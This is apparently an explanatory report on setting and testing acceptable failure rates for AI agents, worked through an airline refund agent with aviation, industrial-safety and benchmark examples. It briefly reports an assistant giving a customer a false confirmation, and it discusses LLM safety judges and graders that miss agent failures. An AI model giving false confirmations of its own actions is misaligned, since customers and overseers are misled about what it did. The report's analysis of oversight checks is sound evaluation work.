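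Of the 140 respondents in the August wave, 16% did not deploy autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 organisations. The July wave had 108 respondents, according to the news digest Renascence. If both were random samples and a similar share of July's respondents deployed agents, the true drop would probably be between 6 and 32 percentage points. But the respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each wave surveyed different people, so the surveys did not track changes within individual companies.

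The mix of respondents also changed, with people who have the final say over AI purchases rising from 44% of the July wave to 53% of the August one. That doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell even further among these decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times reposted, the share was about two-thirds, though it may have been counted differently. With that wave included, the results look less like a steady loss of trust, and July may have been unusually high.

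The surveys also do not establish that failures caused the caution. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year. In July, according to Renascence, companies that had already suffered such failures were moving faster than others to remove human review, even though the failures would be a good reason to bring it back. Companies that use agents most heavily may have both more failures and more to gain from automation, which would produce this pattern even if each failure made them a little more careful.

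## How the acceptable failure rate is set for each level of consequence

Companies need a way to decide which actions agents can take without human review. An airline might accept a wrong seat assignment in one booking out of 50, but not a wrongly cancelled flight. The failure rate it can accept for each action depends on what a failure costs, what a success is worth and what a review costs.

### When an agent may act and when it needs review

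Suppose each refund that the agent gets right is worth B to the airline, mostly in staff time, and each one it gets wrong costs L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, letting it act is worth on average

p × B − (1 − p) × L

If leaving the work to staff counts as zero, the airline gains from letting the agent act when this amount is positive, which happens when

p > L / (L + B)

If a success is worth $10, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time when a failure costs $50, 99.8% when it costs $5,000, and 99.9998% when it costs $5 million.

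An operator could apply this rule to each run by using the agent's confidence as p. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act when its confidence is above 80%. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested a cutoff of 0.8 on five models that answer questions about medical images, using confidence scores from two probes trained on everyday photographs. In 12 of the 28 combinations of model, probe and dataset where the cutoff accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Nothing known in advance showed which combinations would exceed 20%, so an operator has to check the scores against its own graded runs before using them this way.

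A similar calculation shows when to pay for a review. Let f be the failure rate, c the cost of a review and d the catch rate, which depends on reviewers' workload and on how often they expect to find errors. A review prevents an average loss of f × d × L, so skipping it is cheaper when

f < c / (d × L)

If reviewers miss too many failures, even reviewed use can lose money. With review, each run is worth on average (1 − f) × B − c − f × (1 − d) × L, which is positive when

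f < (B − c) / (B + (1 − d) × L)

The table uses a review cost of $5, a catch rate of 80% and a benefit of $10.

| Loss per failure | The agent can act alone if it fails less often than | Reviewed use is worthwhile if it fails less often than |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12.5% (1 in 8) | 25% (1 in 4) |
| $5,000 | 0.125% (1 in 800) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| $5 million | 0.000125% (1 in 800,000) | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |

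Above the second limit, staff should do the work by hand. The two limits are close together, so review can't make up for an agent that is far too unreliable. If an agent fails 1% of the time and each failure loses $5 million, the failures that reviewers miss would cost an average of $10,000 per action.

When failures vary in severity, the operator should replace f × L with the average loss per run. Agent A fails on 10% of refunds and loses $10 each time, while agent B fails on 1% but occasionally loses $100,000. Reviewing a refund costs $5. It would prevent an average loss of 80 cents for agent A and about $8 for agent B, assuming that reviewers catch severe failures as often as mild ones. The airline should therefore review agent B's refunds but not agent A's, even though agent B fails less often.

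*Key Findings*, Princeton University's summary of the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automation such as customer service or database management. That is surely right for a database that nobody can restore, but the same success rate would be good enough for agent A's job.

### Losses that an average can't cover

Suppose a company takes 100 actions a day that could each lose $5 million, and its agent fails on one in 800,000. The formula implies that the company should be indifferent between reviewing these actions and not reviewing them. Skipping review would save about $1.8 million over ten years, but the chance of at least one $5 million loss would be 37%, compared with about 9% with review. A very large company might not care which it chose. A company with $2 million in reserve should care, because one failure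 would put it out of business before later savings could make up the loss.

For ruinous losses, a company can instead start from the chance of ruin that it is prepared to accept. If it accepts a chance R over n actions, and R is small, the failure rate has to stay below roughly

f < R / n

Keeping the chance of ruin to 1% over the same ten years allows one failure in about 36 million actions. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, because once a loss is large enough to close the company, a larger one makes no difference.

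Expected loss also works badly for harm that money can't repair, such as a death or the publication of somebody's medical records. The people harmed are often not the ones who save money by skipping reviews, but the formula adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one party.

Estimates of very small probabilities are also hard to trust. An engineer may calculate that an agent will destroy a database once in 36 million runs. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation rests on a serious mistake matters more than the calculated figure.

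Some organisations therefore set hard limits, which no benefit elsewhere can offset. A hard limit works only if somebody can tell when an action would cross it. A permission setting can enforce "never delete production data", but "never cause serious harm" is unusable as a limit because the agent would have to foresee the harm, which is often what it gets wrong.

### Targets in aviation

Aviation regulators combine numerical targets with hard limits. The US regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), sorts failures by their worst effects and sets a maximum probability for each class.

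| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possible injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

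The billion-hour target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, traces the target to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours. About a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. To improve on that, regulators aimed for less than one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided that rate equally among them, which gives less than one per billion hours for each.

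The figure comes from the accident record of the 1970s and a round-number estimate of how many ways an aircraft can crash, so the FAA doesn't apply it as a strict limit. A calculated probability of three in a billion can still pass, and the agency states that its figures are guidelines, not goals for the accident rate. Meeting the figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

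The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight and make sure the aircraft survives. In practice, a catastrophe therefore requires several failures at once, and designers also have to check that those failures don't share a cause.

For an AI agent, the equivalent rule would be that no single wrong decision by the model could do irreparable harm. Adding a second copy of the same model probably wouldn't satisfy this rule, because both copies could rely on the same outdated policy.

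The guidance also says that if a failure would be catastrophic only when the crew received no warning, the failure and the loss of its warning must together be extremely improbable. An agent's confidence score is a warning of this kind, and in a confident error both the agent and the warning fail. The two often fail together, so an operator can't multiply their separate probabilities to estimate how often both will fail.

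The FAA also doesn't let manufacturers assume that pilots will catch, say, 80% of problems, because it considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible at present. Manufacturers have to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act in time. A refund desk where each employee has 29 seconds per refund would probably fail the last check.

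### Safety integrity levels

Factories and chemical plants use a different scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. The levels apply to functions that protect people from a hazard, such as a valve that shuts off the supply when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

The required level depends on how often the hazard arises and how often the operator can tolerate an accident. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the shut-off may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several methods besides this simple one, and the choice among them depends on the industry and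 the circumstances.

The standard has two sets of limits. For functions that a plant needs at most once a year, it limits the probability of failure each time the function is called on. For functions needed more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, reproduces the first set in its documentation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
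|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns describe similar levels of safety, though they look very different. If a plant needs a function once a year and the function fails once in 10,000 demands, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 10,000 years, or 88 million hours.

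Quoting these figures without their units can easily lead to errors. Rabanser and colleagues summarise SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000 and give no unit. That matches neither column, since the upper limit for SIL 4 is 1 in 10,000 per demand or 1 in 100 million per hour. They also give the aviation target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, without mentioning that it applies to each failure condition.

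The choice of unit matters a great deal for an agent. Suppose an airline claimed that its refund agent met SIL 4 because it failed on only one refund in 10,000. At 10,000 refunds a day, the agent would fail once a day, which is about four million times the hourly limit for SIL 4. A target for an agent should therefore include its unit, such as runs, tool calls or hours, and the expected number of runs.

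### Error budgets

Companies that run large websites usually set a reliability target below 100%, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. Over 30 days, this allows about 43 minutes of downtime. While some of the budget remains, engineers may release new features, which sometimes cause failures. Once they have used up the budget, they stop most releases and work on reliability.

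An airline could do the same with its agent. A target of 99.9% at 10,000 refunds a day allows 300 failures in 30 days. If a new version fails 30 times a day, it will use up the budget in ten days, and the airline can then return to the old version or have staff approve refunds again. An outdated policy document that causes 500 wrong decisions a day would use it up in about 14 hours.

A failure budget that counts every failure equally has the same weakness as an average success rate. The airline can instead set the budget in money. A budget of $15,000 a month would cover 300 failures at $50 each, but a single $5,000 failure would use a third of it. The airline can also keep a separate failure budget for each consequence level, so that having few seat-assignment errors in a month doesn't make a wrongly cancelled flight acceptable.

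Error budgets work less well for agents than for websites because an agent's errors are harder to notice than a website outage. A wrong refund counts against the budget only if somebody finds it, so an agent with many undetected failures can seem well within its limits. A budget also makes no sense for ruinous harm, because setting one means accepting some failures, and no company should accept even one destroyed customer database a year.

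### Comparison with the people who do the work now

So far, the calculation has assumed that staff never make mistakes. If they fail at a rate h and their failures cost the same, the agent is the better choice when

f < (B + h × L) / (B + L)

Suppose staff get 1% of cases wrong and each success by the agent is still worth $10. The agent may then fail on up to 17.5% of cases when a failure costs $50, but only 1.2% when it costs $5,000 and just over 1% when it costs $5 million. The savings in staff time make up for a much less reliable agent when failures are cheap, but they hardly matter when failures are expensive, so the agent then has to be about as reliable as the people it replaces.

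The last figure is 8,000 times the 0.000125% at which the airline could skip review, because one limit is for deciding whether the agent should replace staff and the other is for deciding whether a $5 review is worth paying for. An agent that fails slightly less often than staff at a $5 million task still needs checking, as do the staff. Any sensible company would already require a second signature for such actions, rather than let one employee with a 1% failure rate take them alone, so the fair comparison is between the agent and the whole existing process, including its checks.

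The human failure rate also needs measuring, because it can be higher than people assume, as it is when emergency department staff record patients' urgency levels. Both rates have to be measured on the same cases. If staff handle the difficult refunds and the agent handles the easy ones, the agent will look better than it is.

An agent that fails as often as an employee can still pose more risk, because it can repeat one mistake thousands of times. A company that replaces 20 employees with one agent may have fewer failures in most months but occasionally a far worse one.

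### How weighting errors by harm changes the amount of usable work

An operator can also set one error limit for all its work and give severe errors more weight. It then determines how much of the work the agent can do within that limit.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated this for medical images. In their main analysis, every error counted equally, whether the model misidentified the type of scan or missed an abnormality. In a further analysis, they sorted 41 question types into low, moderate and high harm, with weights of 1, 3 and 9. They looked for the largest share of the weighted work that a system could accept without review while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%. The table gives that share for three of the confidence scores they tested. BICR is one of the probes.

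| Confidence score | SLAKE, equal weights | SLAKE, weights 1, 3, 9 | GMAI-MMBench, equal weights | GMAI-MMBench, weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 34.6% | 19.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Probability that the model gives to its own answer being true | 29.5% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 25.1% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

The weights roughly halved the share of usable answers on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-ray, CT and MRI images. On GMAI-MMBench, which covers many more medical fields, they slightly raised that share for the scores that allowed at least some answers to be accepted.

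The difference comes from which questions the models got wrong most often. On SLAKE, accuracy was lower on high-harm questions, so the answers a system could safely accept were mostly to lower-harm ones. On GMAI-MMBench, the models did better on high-harm questions. Disease diagnosis was among their best tasks, and image quality grading was among their worst.

Operators therefore can't assume that severe errors are either more or less common than mild ones. If an airline's agent struggles with multi-airline itineraries, which tend to be expensive, weighting its errors by severity could halve the number of refunds it can pay on its own. If the agent mainly struggled with small claims for snacks and seat fees, weighting would let it pay more refunds on its own.

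The percentages are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best cutoff after seeing all the answers. A language model drafted the harm levels and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician did so. A 20% limit is also very generous for medical advice. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues required statistical assurance that at most 5% of accepted answers were wrong, no combination they tested could meet that requirement.

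### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and measures for this can include backups and fail-safe plans. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

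Article 15 sets no numerical limit. If a provider declared that its system is right 92% of the time, the article would not determine whether that is enough. Article 9, on risk management, is closer to the approach described here because it requires providers to identify risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. But it lets the provider judge what is acceptable, at least initially.

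These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting job applications and emergency medical triage. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to another firm, VdA. The delay covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, which are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

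An ordinary refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even after 2027. The airline could still be liable under other laws for what its agent tells customers, as Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation.

### Objections to numerical limits

Critics can reasonably doubt that aviation targets mean much for AI agents. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because pumps wear out in fairly regular ways and thousands of them are in use. An agent's errors, by contrast, come from misunderstandings and missing knowledge, and can change with every model update.

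The FAA's guidance largely supports this objection. It uses probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex software, where nobody can test every state, it relies instead on a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. Developers write down what the software must do, check that the requirements are complete, and verify that the design meets them. A language model has no complete written requirements to verify it against, so this method doesn't work for one either.

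The billion-hour figure is of little use for agents, and a developer who claims to have met it probably doesn't understand where it comes from. Other parts of the aviation approach do transfer. An operator can classify actions by their worst effects, demand stronger evidence for the more serious classes, and ensure that no single error is catastrophic. Researchers at Princeton University similarly propose minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before deployment.

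A more practical objection is that L is a guess. Nobody at the airline knows what an average wrong cancellation costs, counting lost customers and bad publicity. If the estimate is ten times too low, the acceptable failure rate will be ten times too high.

Often a rough estimate is enough. If the airline has measured a failure rate of 1%, it can turn the formula around and calculate the loss at which a review starts to pay for itself:

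L = c / (d × f) = $5 / (0.8 × 0.01) = $625

The airline then only has to decide whether a failure costs more or less than $625. The answer is obvious for a wrong seat assignment or a destroyed booking system. But the reply is weaker when rare failures account for most of the average cost, because the airline may leave out a kind of failure it has never seen. That omission always makes the estimate too low, which is another reason to use hard limits for the most serious actions.

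Strict limits can also cause harm by delaying the use of an agent that makes fewer errors than people do. Suppose a hospital's night staff miss 5% of urgent messages and an agent would miss 3%. If the hospital insists on a 0.1% rate before using the agent, patients continue to face the 5% rate, perhaps for years. The formulas allow for this if the operator counts the harm of not using the agent, but organisations easily forget it because people blame them for harm a new system causes and seldom for harm it would have prevented.

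This is a good argument against setting limits far stricter than the existing process meets when the harm is of the same kind. It is weaker when the agent introduces a new and much larger risk. If the same agent could delete all the patients' records, the hospital would be right to refuse it, no matter how many messages it handled better. The hospital could keep most of the benefit by letting the agent read and sort messages but not change records.

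### Lowering the loss instead of the failure rate

The acceptable failure rate is inversely proportional to L, the loss from a failure, so an operator can cut L tenfold instead of making the agent ten times as reliable. Cutting L is usually much easier. An engineer can remove a permission in an afternoon to limit the loss, whereas nobody knows how to make an agent that fails once in 100 runs fail only once in 100,000.

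The table applies three restrictions to the airline's agent, again with a $5 review and a catch rate of 80%.

| Restriction | Loss per failure | Failure rate at which the agent can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one booking at a time, not a whole flight | $5 million → $5,000 | 0.000125% → 0.125% |
| Pay at most $500 without approval | $5,000 → $500 | 0.125% → 1.25% |
| Hold cancelled tickets for 24 hours before releasing the seats | $5,000 → $545 | 0.125% → 1.15% |

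The first restriction causes the airline almost no inconvenience, because it rarely cancels whole flights and staff can do it when necessary. Pan and colleagues recommend having a separate program enforce a written list of the agent's permitted tools and targets, its prohibited actions, and the actions that need human confirmation.

This moves the strictest reliability target from the agent to the permission check. Suppose the agent would wrongly try to cancel a whole flight once a year, and the airline could tolerate one such cancellation in 1,000 years. The check may then fail on at most one attempt in 1,000. That is demanding, but a permission check is a small, conventional program that behaves the same way each time, so engineers can inspect it in a way they can't inspect a language model. They still have to make sure the agent can't get the same result by other means, such as cancelling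 all 180 bookings one by one.

Capping each refund leaves a similar gap, because many small wrong refunds can add up, so the airline also needs a cap on the total. If it normally pays $1 million in refunds a day, it could stop the agent at $1.2 million. That would halt a sudden surge in wrong refunds, but not the extra $50,000 a day caused by an outdated policy. Separate caps for each type of ticket would detect smaller increases, but they would also stop the agent more often when a storm disrupts many flights and customers most need refunds.

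The value of an undo function depends on how many errors people notice in time. The $545 in the table assumes that the airline or the passenger notices 90% of wrong cancellations within 24 hours and that these cost $50 each, while the other 10% cost $5,000 each. The unnoticed errors account for $500 of the $545. If people noticed 99% of them, the average loss would fall to about $100, and the agent could act alone with a failure rate of about 6%.

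The airline could raise that share by sending passengers a list of the flights it has just cancelled. The list should come from the booking system rather than the agent, because in the Delta case a message from the assistant would only have repeated its false confirmation.

Undo functions can also fail without anyone noticing, as Wu's backup did for 60 days. Under an FAA rule of thumb for such hidden failures, the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure could go unnoticed should be below 1 in 1,000. If a backup stops working once every two years on average and the operator tests it every 60 days, the result is about 8%. To meet the rule, the operator would have to test it about every 17 hours.

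## How a reliability claim is tested before and after deployment

An airline may decide that its agent can fail on at most one refund in 1,000. To check whether the agent meets that limit, the airline has to estimate the failure rate by counting the failures in a sample of runs. The sample often has to be larger than people expect.

### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose the agent handles n test refunds without a failure. If its true failure rate were q and the runs were independent, the chance of a clean test would be (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the airline needs a test that an agent failing at rate q would pass at most 5% of the time:

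(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so

n ≈ 3 / q

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 |

One in 20 agents with a failure rate exactly at the limit would still pass. The risk of a false pass grows if the airline keeps adjusting the agent and retesting it until it passes. If ten successive versions all fail on 1% of refunds, the chance that at least one of them completes 300 runs without a failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

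A test that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. The airline can allow a few failures so that good agents pass more often, but it then needs more runs for the same confidence. The table shows this tradeoff for a limit of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent failing 0.5% of the time passes | Chance that an agent failing 0.1% of the time passes |
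|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 470 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 77% | Over 99% |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, instead calculate how likely a system with a clean record is to keep running without failure. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance that the system runs for a further period t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). So after 300 clean refunds, there is an even chance that the next 300 will also be clean. To have a 99% chance of completing a day's 10,000 refunds without a failure, the airline would first need 990,000 clean ones.

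These figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody could use a figure measured in one environment to calculate the figure for another. An airline should therefore draw its test requests at random from its own logs. Engineers who write the requests themselves will tend to leave out the kinds they didn't anticipate.

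### Why repeats count for less than new tasks

Suppose the airline runs 60 different requests five times each, and all 300 runs succeed. This doesn't support a claim that the agent fails at most 1% of the time. If the agent misreads the rules for one kind of ticket, it will probably misread them on every repeat, so the repeats add little evidence about kinds of tickets that the 60 requests don't include.

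Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. A repeat run is as informative as a run of a new task when ρ is 0, but adds nothing when ρ is 1 because repeats always agree. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

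With five runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the airline's 300 runs are equivalent to about 100 independent runs and support a claim of only 3%. With a ρ of 1, they are equivalent to 60 and support a claim of 5%. Running the same 60 requests more often hardly helps, because at a ρ of 0.5 they can never be equivalent to more than 120 independent runs (60 / ρ).

Princeton's scores for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, 62.8% accuracy and 0.60 outcome consistency, imply a ρ of about 0.46. Running each of the 165 questions five times, 825 runs in all, therefore estimates the model's average accuracy about as precisely as running 290 different questions once each.

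A test with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, so the cautious approach is to count each task once, however many times the agent repeated it. Repeats are still the only way to measure pass^k and to find out whether the agent fails a task consistently or only occasionally.

Different tasks can also share conditions that affect their results. Three thousand refunds handled in one afternoon all depend on the same policy document and booking software, so their results can't show how the agent will perform after either one changes.

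### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see flight software fail in testing. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

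Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement does not remove the need for long testing, because early fixes remove the faults that appear often and the remaining ones are rare. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

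Running redundant versions of a program leaves the same problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail at once about every 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

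Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that handle few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it applies to many agents. If a simulated refund takes five minutes and the airline runs 1,000 copies of the agent at once, it can finish 300,000 test refunds in about 25 hours.

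In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that grades the results is correct. They also reject a common reading of the earlier paper, that testing can never support a failure rate below about one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it.

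### What engineers do instead

The most useful response is to design the whole system so that no complex part needs a failure rate too low to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that barred engineers from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any higher reliability had to come from separate protection systems. NASA's Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways.

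This approach works well for the airline's permission check, which may let through at most one forbidden cancellation in 1,000 attempts. To support that limit, engineers need about 3,000 varied attempts with no failures, and a conventional program can process them in minutes.

Engineers also rely on a development method's track record, but it gives less assurance than they might like. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and we had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next project will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A vendor whose last ten agents all met their targets therefore has a 92% chance of meeting the next one, provided that the new project resembles the old ones.

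Regulators have sometimes accepted evidence of good practice in place of a measured reliability figure. Littlewood and Strigini object that rules for airliner software required a very low failure probability but allowed evidence that couldn't establish it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have society openly accept a less demanding target, at least early in a system's life, or decide not to use the system.

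### When the answer key is wrong

Unreliable grading is already a practical problem in testing agents. Amazon's AGI group checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test, and found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, and calibration and safety improved for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The faulty tasks had therefore made most agents look more dangerous than they were.

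*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives figures for an agent based on GPT-4o. The task counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tasks included | Average success | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 39.6% | 18.0% |
| 34, without wrong answer keys | 49.4% | 26.5% |
| 31, also without faulty customer instructions | 52.3% | 29.0% |

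In each row, the agent solved nine tasks in all five runs. Its pass^5 rose by 11 points only because the researchers stopped counting tasks that it could hardly have been expected to solve every time.

Reviewers don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. This study removed 19, Amazon's group found 24, and τ³-bench, a later revision, changed 29 of the 50. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that the revision fixes only part of the problem. Two of its tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause in the airline's policy, but the answer key allows a workaround in one task and rejects it in the other. An agent that applied the clause consistently could still fail one of them, unless it picked up the difference from the customer's instructions.

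A faulty test can also pass agents that should fail. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the correct solution makes no change to the database, so a check of the final records can't distinguish an agent that rightly refused a request from one that did nothing. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the tests instead rejected the official solutions to 22 of 66 tasks when *Veritas* ran them in its own environment.

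Reviewing tasks before use catches some of this. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, checked all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. An airline writing its own tests should expect a similar amount of work. It can start with the tasks that the agent fails, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) does by comparing each failed run with the policy and the answer key. But that finds only the test errors that make an agent look worse, so the airline also has to check a sample of successes.

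### How steady model-based judges are

Some failures, such as a skipped identity check, leave no trace in the final records, so researchers often have a language model read the whole run and judge it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested five such judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Each judge read records of agents' actions and a written safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers then reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Separately, the researchers made the policy more lenient.

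| Judge | Disagreement between identical reruns | Extra changes when exceptions move to the front of the policy | Changes when a strict policy becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues found that making the policy lenient changed several times as many verdicts as meaningless changes did, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningless and meaningful changes with comparable strength. The inconsistency between reruns is more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, was unaffected by rewording but still gave different verdicts in 6.3% of pairs of identical reruns. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases,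 so judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary work. The test also wouldn't detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

Even a small error rate makes a judge unsuitable for measuring rare failures. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge flags and e the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. The share of runs it flags is

f × s + (1 − f) × e

If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of those runs and 3% of the good ones, it flags about 3.9% of all runs, and more than three-quarters of those flags are false. The airline could calculate the true failure rate from the share of runs flagged, but only if it knew precisely how often the judge flags good runs. If that rate might be anywhere from 2% to 4%, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.1%.

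False flags are the easier problem, because staff can read every flagged run. Missed failures increase the number of clean runs the airline needs. If a grader detects a share s of failures, that number is about 3 / (s × q) instead of 3 / q, so it doubles when the grader detects only half of them. If the grader can't detect some kind of failure at all, clean runs provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are. The airline can estimate s by planting known failures among the test runs and counting how many the grader finds.

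### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, so engineers also try to work out in advance how a system could fail. Their standard method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI by listing each way the system can fail, its likely causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would prevent or limit it. The table applies four of their entries to a refund agent.

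| Failure mode | Example | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The agent cancels another passenger's ticket | The action's target doesn't match the request | A separate check of every action, and a way to undo it |
| Tool failure | A flight search returns nothing during an outage | More tool errors and longer runs | A program that monitors each tool and cuts off a failing one |
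| Drift | The airline introduces a new type of fare | More errors on a fixed set of known cases | Retesting, with the new fares going to staff meanwhile |
| Overconfidence | The agent pays a wrong refund with 95% confidence | Errors among high-confidence runs | Recalibration, and passing doubtful cases to a person |

The analysis covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Pan and colleagues try to widen it by asking about four levels in turn: the separate components, the agent's cycle of acting and checking, its conduct within its authority, and how several agents and their overseers work together.

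Pan and colleagues recommend first testing an agent under representative conditions, then deliberately making those conditions worse. Engineers can run far more tasks than usual, supply harder or corrupted inputs, or disrupt the agent's environment, for example by changing a tool's data format halfway through a run.

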